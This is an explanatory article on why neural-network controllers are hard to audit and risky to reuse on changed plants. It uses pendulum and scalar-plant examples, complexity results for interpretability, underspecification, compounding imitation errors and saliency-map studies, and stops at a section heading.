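# Why neural-network controllers are hard to audit, and the risk of reusing them on new problems

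## What a neural-network controller is and what an audit asks of it

A neural-network controller is software that uses an artificial neural network to turn sensor readings into commands for a machine. The network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training, not written by an engineer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among the fields where such controllers have spread. They often work well, but the people who build them can rarely state the procedure that the finished network follows. This makes it hard to say how well that procedure will work when the machine, the data or the task changes. It also makes it hard to audit the controller, which means examining independently whether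 it does what its makers require, and why.

### One pendulum, two controllers

Control engineers call the machine or process under control the plant. Its state is the set of quantities that determine what it will do next if left alone. The controller reads the state and issues a command, the command changes the state, and the controller reads the new state. This cycle is called feedback, and the controller and plant together form the closed loop. Unlike an error in a single calculation, a slightly wrong command in a closed loop shifts the next reading, which shifts the next command, and the plant can drift into states that nobody tested.

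The usual plant for teaching all this is the inverted pendulum, a rod standing upright on a pivot like a broomstick on a palm. Two numbers describe its state, the angle from upright and the angular speed, and the command u is the torque of a motor at the pivot. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version with a mass of 1 kilogram, a length of 1 metre and a motor limit of 15 newton-metres. Without friction and outside disturbances, its physics fits on a line:

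angular acceleration = 9.81·sin(angle) + u

Gravity pulls harder the further the rod leans, so without a command any lean gets worse. A classical controller answers with

u = −k1·angle − k2·angular speed

where k1 and k2 are two fixed numbers, the gains. The k1 term pushes against the lean and the k2 term against the motion. For small angles sin(angle) is nearly equal to the angle itself, and putting the law into the physics gives

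angular acceleration = (9.81 − k1)·angle − k2·angular speed

School algebra then shows that, close to upright, the rod settles back if and only if k1 is larger than 9.81 and k2 is larger than zero. This controller is legible, meaning that a competent engineer can read its procedure, state it and check it against requirements.

A small neural network in the same place might have 2 inputs (angle and speed), two hidden layers of 64 units each and 1 output (the torque). Each unit in the first layer has a weight for the angle, a weight for the speed and a constant called the bias, so the layer has 64 × 3 = 192 numbers. Each unit in the second layer has 64 weights and a bias, which adds 64 × 65 = 4,160. The output unit also has 64 weights and a bias, which adds 65. The network has 4,417 weights in total, counting the biases as weights.

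One pass through the network is simple arithmetic. Suppose the rod leans by 0.10 radians, about 6 degrees, and is falling at 0.20 radians per second. A first-layer unit with weights 1.5 and −0.5 and bias −0.02 computes 1.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.03. The unit passes this result on because it is positive; if it were negative, the unit would pass on zero. This rule, called ReLU, is the only step that involves more than multiplying and adding. The other 63 units do the same with their own weights and biases, each second-layer unit does the same with all 64 results, and the output unit computes a weighted sum of the second layer's results. The whole pass takes 4,288 multiplications, compared with two for the classical law.

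The extra work brings little benefit for a pendulum near upright. *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports that a classical method, which recomputed a linear control law at every instant, gave a better result on an inverted pendulum than the paper's own neural controller. Networks become attractive when the best command is a complicated function of the state, or when a good classical method is too slow to run on the machine.

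### How the weights get their values

In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to control Sigi, a two-wheeled balancing robot about 14 centimetres tall, because the robot's small processor could not run their model predictive controller fast enough. That controller plans 30 steps ahead within the robot's limits and repeats the planning at every step. They solved the planning problem in advance for 2,288,807 states and trained a network of 403 weights to copy the answers. In this method, called imitation learning, the training procedure repeatedly compares the network's command with the expert's and adjusts every weight in the direction that shrinks the difference. The expert here was the model predictive controller, but it can also be a human.

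On the real robot, the network held position more accurately than a linear law with four gains (an average error of 1.7 centimetres against 2.8), but its average pitch error was larger (0.024 radians against 0.017). Which controller is better depends on the requirement, and that matters for audits.

Reinforcement learning trains a network without an expert. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to balance a pendulum on a cart in simulation by giving it one point for every hundredth of a second in which the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright. The network, which engineers call a policy in this setting, at first produces useless commands with some random variation. Training then makes the commands that preceded high scores more likely. It stopped once the pendulum stayed up for 1,950 steps,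 or 19.5 seconds. The score did not specify how the network should balance the pendulum. Xu and Tran also say they chose the widths of the two hidden layers, 36 and 10 units, arbitrarily.

The remaining common method is to compress a table into a network. For the pendulum, an engineer could divide angle and speed into 1,000 values each, compute the best torque for all million combinations, and train a network to reproduce the table. The network stores 4,417 numbers instead of a million, and researchers have done the same with tables for aircraft collision avoidance. An auditor can look up any entry in the table, however large, and each entry comes from a calculation. The network only approximates those entries, and between them it supplies values that the original calculation never produced.

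### From adaptive neurons to current networks

As early as 1964, Widrow's *Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control* described a digital controller built of adaptive neurons, and treated choosing a command as recognising patterns in the state. According to lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, a later pole-balancer by Tolat and Widrow took as input pairs of 5-by-11-pixel images, 100 milliseconds apart, and learned from 4,225 such pairs whether a teacher would push left or right. It needed only a threshold and 110 weights, one for each pixel in the pair. Anyone could have printed those weights as two small pictures and seen which pixels counted towards a push to the left.

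Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) introduced trial-and-error learning to neural-network control in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, where two neuron-like elements learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart. In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) had the same design learn on a physical pendulum in real time, which to their knowledge had not been done before. Control theorists meanwhile worked on neural networks in controllers that keep adjusting themselves during operation, and *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) dates a well-established literature on the subject to the 1990s. More computing power later allowed far bigger networks, which were too big to inspect by printing the weights and looking at them. Industry has been slower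 than laboratories to take up controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and Xu and Tran note that firms often hesitate to adopt them, citing safety.

### What "we understand it" can mean

Engineers who say they understand a neural-network controller may mean that they know how they trained it, that they can compute its output for any input, or that they know what procedure its weights carry out. These claims are independent and the evidence for each is different, so people who disagree about these controllers can easily misunderstand each other.

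The training procedure is usually well understood, but knowing it doesn't explain why it produced a particular set of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even designers with full access to the process don't fully understand how the weights evolve during training, because the result is sensitive to the random starting weights and the training data, and because each adjustment affects the next.

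An auditor can always compute every output of a neural-network controller. Xu and Tran print their entire controller as one formula, with two nested rounds of multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero. A patient person could calculate its outputs on paper.

Knowledge of the procedure is usually the missing part. Lillicrap and Kording, discussing image and Go networks whose weights are fully available, wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how the processing works. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of image-recognition networks, similarly concludes that the main thing known about good weights is that optimisation can find them. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a real description of the procedure would let an engineer write a working network without training. The classical pendulum law easily meets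 this standard, since an engineer can write it down directly.

An episode in Xu and Tran's laboratory suggests that the gap can matter even for something as simple as a pendulum. Their better controller, trained on an accurate model of the apparatus, kept a real pendulum up and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. But it recovered quickly from taps in one direction and slowly from taps in the other, although the physics is the same on both sides. Although they knew the training procedure and had the formula, they found this asymmetry by tapping the rod. The classical law has no such asymmetry, because flipping the signs of angle and speed flips the sign of the command. A few lines of code comparing the network's outputs for mirrored states would have exposed the flaw, but someone would have had to think of that check first, whereas an auditor with a legible procedure doesn't have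 to think of every check.

Two things weaken the case for pessimism. First, Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about complicated domains, such as recognising thousands of kinds of object. They expect compact models to exist in simple domains, and their example, the reflex that steadies the eyes as the head turns, is a control loop. A network that balances a rod may well have a short description that nobody has extracted. Second, with only two inputs, an engineer can plot the torque over angle and speed and inspect the whole surface. This quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. At 100 values per input, two inputs need 10,000 points, four need 100 million, and ten need 10^20. Detailleur and colleagues, whose state had four quantities, could plot only a slice of their network, with both speeds held at zero.

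### What an auditor checks, and what is left to check

An auditor of conventional control software traces each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and each line back to the requirement it serves. For the pendulum, "never command more than 15 newton-metres" leads to a line that caps the torque, and "oppose the lean" leads to the k1 term. In a network, the code is a generic loop of multiplications and additions, identical for a pendulum and a reactor. Everything specific to the task is in the weights, which don't correspond to individual requirements. An auditor can still trace the parts that engineers add by hand. For example, Detailleur and colleagues attached two extra units that hold the command within 2 volts, and adjusted the last layer so that a robot standing perfectly upright gets a command of zero. The rest of the network can't be traced this way, so European aviation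 regulators propose to rely instead on "learning assurance", which is evidence about how developers managed the data and the training.

An auditor next checks the stability margins, which are the amounts by which the plant or the motor may differ from the design before the loop fails. With k1 = 20 and k2 = 5, the rod stays up near upright as long as the motor delivers more than 9.81/20, or 49 per cent, of the commanded torque, and the loop tolerates a delay of about 0.19 seconds. In any small region where no unit of a ReLU network switches between zero and a positive value, the network reduces to a formula like the classical one, with two gains and a constant, so an auditor can compute margins at the upright position. The gains change once a unit switches, so those margins may not hold at a lean of 10 degrees. Detailleur and colleagues described the stability of Sigi's closed loop as unknown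 until they had constructed a separate mathematical proof, which covers a limited set of states around upright and a simplified, linear model of the robot.

Auditors also ask what happens when components fail. If the pendulum's speed sensor sticks at zero, the k2 term vanishes, and an engineer can tell from the equation that the rod will swing back and forth with a period of about two seconds, without falling or settling. With a network, the engineer has to simulate each fault separately, because one can't infer the network's response to a noisy sensor from its response to a stuck one.

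That leaves testing, which needs no written algorithm. According to the European Space Agency's project page *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), the standard test for trained networks in spaceflight dynamics is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the controller from many randomly drawn starting points. However many runs there are, the points between them go unchecked, and researchers know that networks can fail on isolated, odd inputs. For a linear law, a few tests are enough to predict the results of the others, because doubling the disturbance doubles the response, up to the motor's limit. Testers can't assume a comparable relation between neighbouring states in a network of 4,417 weights unless somebody proves it.

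Simulated tests also depend on the assumptions built into the simulator. Xu and Tran trained a second controller, with the same architecture, on a simplified model that left out friction. It balanced the pendulum in simulation, even on the accurate model, where the only sign of trouble was that the cart went slightly past its 0.2-metre limit. On the physical apparatus it failed to keep the pendulum upright in three of five runs, and in the other two it shook constantly. The task and the weights were unchanged, but there was a distribution shift, a gap between the situations a controller trained on and those it meets in use, probably due in large part to the missing friction term.

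Auditors therefore need evidence on whether users can trust any such controller on the plant and over the range of states it was trained for, and on whether they can trust it anywhere else. A good answer to one question does not settle the other.

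## What mathematics says about reading weights and reusing them

An auditor who can compute every output of a network still faces limits in interpreting its weights, and an engineer faces limits in reusing them on a changed plant. Most of these limits can be explained using only school algebra.

### Different weights, same controller

The first-layer unit of the pendulum network described earlier has weights 1.5 and −0.5 and bias −0.02. If an engineer multiplies all three numbers by 10, the unit outputs 0.3 instead of 0.03 in the worked example. If the engineer also divides the 64 weights from this unit to the second layer by 10, every later number in the network stays the same. The controller then issues the same torque in every state, although 67 of its parameters have changed.

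Rescaling works with any positive factor, because multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that sigmoid and tanh units, which bend smoothly, lack this property. Reordering works for every kind of unit. An engineer can shuffle the 64 units of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the controller's commands. Each layer has about 10^89 possible orders, so reordering alone gives the pendulum network more than 10^178 equivalent versions.

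A quantity that changes under such a transformation is a property of the chosen weights, not of the function the network computes, according to *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026). Individual weights change, so an auditor who finds a weight of 15 on the angle can't infer that the controller reacts strongly to the angle. Rescaling does preserve some combinations of weights, such as the ratios between 1.5, −0.5 and −0.02, which determine the line in the plane of angle and speed along which the unit switches on.

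The ambiguity makes it harder to compare two versions of a controller. A line-by-line comparison of conventional code shows what the programmer changed, but two networks can behave identically even if every weight differs. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore starts by normalising the weights.

Reordering units and rescaling weights aren't always the only ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. If a second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, it always outputs zero, because first-layer units never output a negative number. Its outgoing weight can then take any value. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies such extra freedoms, but it also cites researchers who reconstructed the weights of certain networks up to order and scale, so for those networks the function determines nearly everything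 about the weights. Symmetry is therefore a fairly weak reason for pessimism about reading weights. It rules out reading them one at a time, but doesn't settle whether someone can read them together.

### A different linear law in each region

One can read the weights together by working out the command they jointly produce. In the pendulum network, as long as no unit switches on or off, this command follows the classical control law with two gains and a constant. The whole network therefore consists of such laws, each valid in its own region of the state space.

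The number of regions can be large. If the network had a single layer of 64 units, each unit would switch along a straight line in the plane of angle and speed, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 64 + (64 × 63)/2 = 2,081 regions. The second layer can divide each of these into up to 2,081 smaller regions, so the actual pendulum network has at most about 4.3 million. Trained networks may have far fewer. But with ten inputs instead of two, even one layer of 64 units can produce 184 billion regions.

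With two inputs, a computer can list every region and its law exactly, but the list is a poor description of the controller. The single-layer network has 257 weights, while its list of laws could run to 6,243 numbers, not counting the borders of the regions. The number of regions can also exaggerate how complicated the behaviour is. Suppose one unit responds to leans to the right and another to leans to the left, and each opposes the lean with a gain of 20. The network has two regions but only one law, u = −20·angle. An engineer would want a summary such as "the controller stiffens as the rod leans further", but to get that from the list, someone has to notice the trend across thousands of entries.

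Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, uses control engineering to analyze a network at one operating point at a time. The method approximates the network near that point with a linear model, then computes how strongly the inputs move each hidden unit (its controllability) and how strongly each unit moves the output (its observability). In a toy network with four hidden units, the units' sensitivities to the input at one operating point ranged from 0.07 to 0.74 in magnitude. At operating points where units saturate, meaning that they barely respond to further changes, a different group of units became dominant, so which units matter depends on the operating point.

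Moon's ranking of units would also fail the rescaling test on a ReLU network, though the examples use other kinds of unit. Multiplying a unit in the last hidden layer by 10 multiplies its controllability score by 100 and divides its observability score by 100. The strengths of the network's internal modes stay the same, but the share of them attributed to each unit changes.

### What an explanation costs to compute

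An auditor may not need a full description of the controller. After an unexpected shutdown, for example, it might be enough to know which readings caused it, or what small change in the readings would have prevented it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. The models they studied take yes/no inputs and return a yes/no decision, like a controller that reads a panel of alarms and decides whether to shut down a plant. They compared ReLU networks with decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees) and with perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold.

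| Question about the model | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse this decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the decision on their own? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do any k inputs guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ2p-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

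"Polynomial" means that computing time grows only as a power of the model's size, which is usually manageable. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They believe the Σ2p-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still. At a billion evaluations per second, checking every combination of 30 alarms would take about one second, while checking every combination of 100 would take about 40 trillion years.

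The difference between perceptrons and networks comes from interactions between inputs. In a perceptron, each input adds a fixed amount to the sum, so an auditor can reverse a decision by flipping inputs, starting with those that push the sum furthest toward the opposite decision. In a network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others in arbitrarily complex ways, because ReLU units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT x, and max(0, x + y − 1) computes x AND y. A network can therefore represent any logical formula, so a fast way to count the input settings that give "yes" would also be a fast way to count the solutions of any logic puzzle.

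Whether a model is easy to explain depends on the auditor's question, and readable models are not easier for every question in the table. Finding a smallest sufficient set of inputs is NP-complete even for decision trees, and counting is as hard for perceptrons as for networks.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks from their parts, look for circuits, which are small sets of units that reproduce some behaviour of the network on their own. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that most versions of this search are intractable. Finding a circuit of limited size that works for one given input is NP-complete, and finding one that works for all inputs is Σ2p-complete. Finding a circuit that is only approximately the smallest is also intractable under all five notions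 of approximation they tried.

They also found that keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Barceló and colleagues showed (under standard assumptions and a limit on the precision of the weights) that one of their questions is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The two results are compatible, since a problem can be intractable at 6 layers and even harder at 36.

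Finding a circuit that is faithful on all inputs is harder than finding one that is faithful on a single input, and this matters for audits. Adolfi and colleagues use the difference to partly explain why circuits often look faithful on the inputs researchers tested but fail on others. Methods that run in reasonable time can't be expected to solve the harder problem, so they find circuits that meet a weaker standard.

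One of these weaker results is easy to get. We can switch off the 128 hidden units of the pendulum network one by one, in any order, and check the command for a single state. The command is right with all units on. If it is wrong with all of them off, then at some point switching off one more unit makes it wrong. A computer can find such a point in seven tests by repeatedly halving the range, even though there are more than 10^38 possible subsets of units. The units still on just before that point form a circuit that works and contains at least one indispensable unit, though the others in it may be doing nothing useful.

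Stronger results are sometimes possible for small networks, despite the worst-case theorems. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits with a verifier, a program that can prove that a circuit and the network agree to within a tolerance over a whole continuous neighbourhood of inputs. They tested this on a network trained on TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding a taxiing aircraft. The usual method, which checks sampled inputs, took a hundredth of a second, but only 9.5 per cent of its circuits stayed faithful throughout the neighbourhood. The verified circuits all stayed faithful and were only slightly larger (6.8 components on average against 5.8), but each took three minutes to find. On a set of small photographs, the verified search took about 50 minutes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the largest networks.

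The hardness results show that no method can be fast for every network, unless most computer scientists are wrong about these problems, but any particular trained controller could still be easy to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have internal structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The number of inputs also matters. With only two inputs and a fixed number of layers, the number of regions grows as a power of the width, so a computer can go through all of them and answer many such questions exactly.

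Computational complexity is also an imperfect measure of how easy a model is to understand. Barceló and colleagues say that they don't offer it as the definitive measure, and that they studied explanations of single decisions, not of a model's overall behaviour. A computer can efficiently answer most of their questions about a perceptron with a million inputs, but no engineer could understand the whole perceptron.

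### When one number in the plant changes

Reuse raises a different problem, and the simplest plant that shows it has a single number x as its state, which the controller should bring to zero. At each step the next state is

x' = 1.2x + b·u

Without a command, x grows by 20 per cent per step. The actuator has strength b. Suppose an engineer designed the law u = −x for an actuator with b = 1. Then x' = 1.2x − x = 0.2x, so an initial error of 1 shrinks to 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008 over three steps.

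Now someone fits a stronger actuator with b = 2.5 and keeps the controller. The next state is x' = 1.2x − 2.5x = −1.3x, so the error changes sign and grows by 30% at every step. An initial error of 1 becomes −1.3, then 1.69, then −2.2, and its size exceeds 13 after ten steps. The controller still gives the command its designer intended for each error, but each correction now overshoots by more than the error it corrects.

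A neural network that had learned u = −x would fail in the same way, so legibility doesn't make a control law more robust. Changing the gain doesn't solve the problem either. With u = −kx, the error shrinks only if b·k is between 0.2 and 2.2, so for any fixed k, the strongest actuator the controller works with is 11 times as strong as the weakest. A smaller k raises both limits by the same factor.

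The engineer can predict the failure from the legible law. For k = 1, the safe range of b is 0.2 to 2.2, and 2.5 is outside it. The same algebra shows that changing k to 0.4 fixes the problem, because b·k equals 1 again, which restores the original behaviour without any new data.

For a network, the corresponding calculation guarantees recovery only from small enough starting errors. Four ReLU units can build a law that equals −x for x between −1 and 1 and is three times as steep beyond that, so that u = −3x + 2 for x above 1 (with the mirror image for x below −1). An engineer who linearises this network at x = 0 finds a gain of 1 and the same safe range for b as for the plain law u = −x, from 0.2 to 2.2. This range is correct close to zero, but at b = 1 the loop recovers only from starting errors smaller than 2.5. At b = 1.5, also well inside the range, it recovers only from errors smaller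 than about 1.3. Starting from x = 2 at this value of b, the network takes x to −3.6 and then to 8.9, whereas the plain law takes it to −0.6 and then to 0.18.

These limits are easy to work out by hand for a network with one input and four units. If the network has thousands of weights and several inputs, someone has to compute them region by region or prove a bound that covers many regions at once.

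The repair is also usually harder. If the engineer knows that only b has changed, dividing the network's output by 2.5 restores the old loop exactly, and nobody needs to understand the weights. This works because the change acts at the same place as the command. A longer delay, a tighter motor limit or a new goal usually can't be corrected this way, so the engineer normally has to retrain the network. For a controller like Sigi's, which copies a planner, the engineers would first have to solve the planning problem again for a large set of states. Retraining from a fresh start also produces units that don't correspond to the old ones, so what an auditor learned about individual units no longer applies.

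### Several laws that fit the same data

The steeper law agrees exactly with u = −x on every state between −1 and 1. Suppose an expert follows u = −x and all the training data come from that range. Networks that learned u = −x, the steeper law, or a law that levels off at −1 and +1 outside the range would all match the data without error. Testing them on new states from the same range wouldn't tell them apart.

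At b = 1 and a starting error of 3, the plain law brings the error to 0.6 in one step. From the same start, the levelling law lowers the error more slowly, through 2.6, 2.1 and 1.5, and it would lose control from any start beyond 5. The steeper law sends the error to −3.4, then 4.1, then −5.4, and it keeps growing without limit.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) uses the term "underspecification" for cases where the data and training procedure allow several solutions that score equally well, and an arbitrary factor determines which one training produces. In the paper's experiments, networks that differed only in their random starting values could perform equally well on ordinary tests but differently on tests with altered inputs.

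Training favours some of the solutions that fit over others, and researchers widely believe that it favours simple functions. That would help here, since u = −x is the simplest of the three. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this belief among the field's open problems, because theorists have made it precise only in highly specific settings. The simplest function can also be the wrong one. If the real motor could deliver no more than 1, the levelling law would describe the expert better.

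### How small errors lead away from the data

A controller's behaviour outside its training range matters even if it is meant to stay inside that range, because its own mistakes can push the plant out. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how severe this problem can become, and a simplified version of their argument takes only a few lines.

Suppose that a network copies an expert and, in states that the expert visits, issues a wrong command with probability ε at each step. The run lasts T steps, and each bad step costs 1. If the plant recovered at once from every mistake, the average cost would be ε·T. But after a mistake the plant may be in a state that the expert never visited, where the training data are no guide. In the worst case it never recovers, and a first mistake at step t spoils all the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The probability of a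 first mistake at any given step is at most ε, so the average cost is at most

ε·(T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = ε·T·(T + 1)/2

This bound grows with the square of the horizon T. With one mistake per thousand steps (ε = 0.001) and 100 steps, the bound is about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if the plant recovered at once. With 1,000 steps, or ten seconds for a controller that issues a hundred commands per second, the bound is 500, compared with 1 if the plant recovered at once. The exact average in this worst case is lower, at 368, because the growth slows once a run is likely to include a mistake.

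Feedback often keeps small errors from building up. Suppose the copied law in the scalar plant is always wrong by 0.01, so that x' = 0.2x + 0.01 at b = 1. The state then settles at 0.0125, because each step shrinks the existing deviation to a fifth of its size before adding the new error. This calculation assumes that the error never exceeds 0.01 in any state the plant reaches. Training normally reduces the average error over the data, which can be small even when a few errors are large. A proven limit on the largest error over a region is therefore much more useful to a control engineer than an excellent average.

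Another remedy is to let the copy control the plant during training, record what the expert would have done in the resulting states, and add those actions to the data. This brings the training states closer to those the copy will encounter, but it requires an expert that is still available and a plant that can withstand the copy's early mistakes.

### What guarantees assume about new data

Testing can give statistical guarantees about how often a trained system will fail, and these are quite strong when their assumptions hold. Suppose a controller completes 10,000 independent simulated runs from randomly drawn starting points and never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.03 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing this, so an auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.03 per cent. The calculation doesn't depend on the controller's internals,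 so it works as well for a network as for a classical control law.

This depends on the new runs being independent of each other and coming from the same distribution as the test runs ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Steps within a run aren't independent, because each state depends on the command before it, so the auditor has to count whole runs. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) expect the plant as a whole to routinely deviate slightly from the training conditions, from causes including sensor noise, production tolerances and recalibration. They warn that performance can degrade rapidly once the i.i.d. assumption fails.

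Guarantees can allow for a shift in conditions, but they weaken quickly. If no event is more than 10 percentage points more likely in the new conditions than in the old ones, the guaranteed bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03 per cent to 10.03 per cent. The true rate may still be tiny, but the tests no longer show that it is. If all the tests used b = 1 and the new plant has b = 2.5, the old and new conditions don't overlap, and the guarantee no longer limits the failure rate.

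Ullrich and colleagues describe a more hopeful case, in which a system has learned a fixed relationship, such as a physical law. That relationship should carry over to new conditions, and the remaining risk is that finite data led the system to learn an oversimplified version of it. This risk entirely explains the errors in the plant with three candidate laws, where the expert's rule never changed but two of the three networks still got it wrong outside the data.

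The safe range for the scalar plant, from b = 0.2 to b = 2.2, is a different kind of guarantee. It holds for every b in the range and every starting error, without probabilities or assumptions about where new cases come from. But it relies on the plant's equation being correct, and on someone knowing the control law well enough to put it into that equation.

### Whether a theory of training could change this

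In a recent paper, Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. In their view, the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers know the equations of training exactly and can record every weight at every step, access that researchers in most other sciences lack.

Researchers who think a theory of neural networks is possible point to simplified networks whose training they can solve completely, and to very wide or deep networks that become easier to analyse as they grow. They also cite simple empirical laws that relate performance to the amount of data, computing power and model size, methods for separating the effects of some training settings, and the finding that networks trained separately often develop similar internal representations. They answer the objection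 that decades of effort have produced no such theory by arguing that the successes worth explaining are recent, that experiments are now cheap and fast, and that sciences usually take decades to mature.

If Simon and colleagues are right, some of the limits described here could ease. A theory that predicted which of several equally good solutions training selects would directly address underspecification. If separately trained networks were reliably similar, an auditor might be able to carry findings over from one version of a controller to the next. The evidence on similarity is mixed so far, and they note that it depends heavily on how one measures similarity. One open problem they expect to be solved within a decade is how to formally define the features that networks learn.

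But the theory they describe aims to predict averages and other coarse statistics of training, and gives up rigorous worst-case bounds to do so. That suits someone deciding how much data to buy for the next model. An auditor needs to know about the rare failures of one finished network, and an accurate average may reveal little about those. Stein and Raidl's point that training is sensitive to its random starting weights is compatible with this theory, because averages over many training runs can be predictable even when single runs aren't, just as the pressure of a gas can be predicted without tracking each molecule.

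Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to fail in many small-scale and handcrafted cases, which they accept in exchange for a simple account of the networks that interest them most. Many controllers are small. Sigi's, for example, has 403 weights. For networks of that size, listing the regions or bounding the largest error may remain more useful than a general theory of training.

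## What researchers find when they open a trained controller

The theoretical limits leave open how much someone can learn about a particular trained network. Researchers have mainly tried four methods. They measure which inputs a command is sensitive to (attribution), group the states that a controller passes through (clustering), train small models to read information from the hidden units (probing), or change the output of hidden units and watch the behaviour (intervention). The later methods in this list generally support stronger claims. Attribution and clustering can suggest what procedure the network follows. Probing can show that the network holds some piece of information, but only intervention can show that the network uses it.

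### Which inputs a command depends on

For the pendulum network, attribution means changing the angle or the speed slightly and measuring how much the torque changes. If changing the angle by 0.01 radians changes the torque by 0.2 newton-metres, the sensitivity to the angle is 20 newton-metres per radian. This is the gain of the linear law that the network follows in that region. The next region may have a different gain, so attribution at one state can miss the part of a law that makes the loop diverge, as it would with the steeper law for the scalar plant.

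When the input is an image, researchers draw the sensitivities as a heat map over it, called a saliency map. Some compute the sensitivity to each pixel, while others blur a small patch or paint over an object and record how much the output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about networks' behaviour that rested on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment to test it.

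They then tested networks trained to play two Atari games, using versions in which they could move objects around. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall to get the ball behind it. The saliency map was bright at the tunnel, which suggests that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay about equally bright when the wall moves sideways. But its brightness depended heavily on where it was on the screen. It became dimmer when they moved the wall to the left and brighter when they moved it to the right, and mirroring the whole scene didn't mirror the map.

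In the other game, Amidar, the player covers a set of connected passages while avoiding enemies. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's brightness had no consistent relation to its distance from the player, and moving enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their brightness. These results don't support the guess that the neural network tracks nearby enemies, which was based on enemies seeming brighter when they were close to the player.

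The displayed score was also bright on the saliency map, which is odd, because a player doesn't need the score to avoid enemies. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The network played worse to varying degrees, often because it lost the game early, so it did depend on the score. But the maps looked much the same after each change, and differences in the maps correlated only weakly with differences in reward (coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27). An engineer monitoring the map would have had little warning of failure. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them, which seems right.

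Controllers for machines often read a few sensors instead of an image, which makes attribution easier to check. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) considers networks that use a handful of pressure sensors to control fast airflow, such as the shock waves on a wing. If the most influential sensors are near the foot of the shock, the network is probably responding to the shock it is meant to control. The network may instead be exploiting a simulator error, such as a smeared-out shock, if those sensors are where the flow carries no relevant information.

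Jagtap proposes testing any such explanation by removing sensors. Removing those marked as important should worsen control, while removing the others should not. Engineers could also shift the timing of the commands relative to the shock's oscillation, or change the airspeed slightly, to see whether the network responds to the shock or only to a signal that moves with it. These proposals are sensible, but the paper is a perspective and reports no new experiments. The removal test could also mislead when two neighbouring sensors carry the same signal, because removing either one may change little even though the network relies on the pair.

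Moon's method of ranking hidden units at one operating point is also a kind of attribution, applied to the inside of the network. In a second toy network, with two inputs, six hidden units and two outputs, one internal mode was about 64 times as strong as the other. Moon takes this as a sign that a single pathway carries most of the behaviour near that point. When strongly negative inputs saturated the units, the leading mode's strength fell from 0.198 to 0.060.

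But multiplying out the formulas shows that these strengths depend only on how sensitive the outputs are to the inputs, which anyone can measure without opening the network. The number of modes also can't exceed the number of inputs or outputs, so a controller that outputs six torques would have at most six modes in any state, however complicated its internal procedure. Moon didn't apply the method to a controller or check the ranking by changing any unit.

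### Ten phases in a running gait

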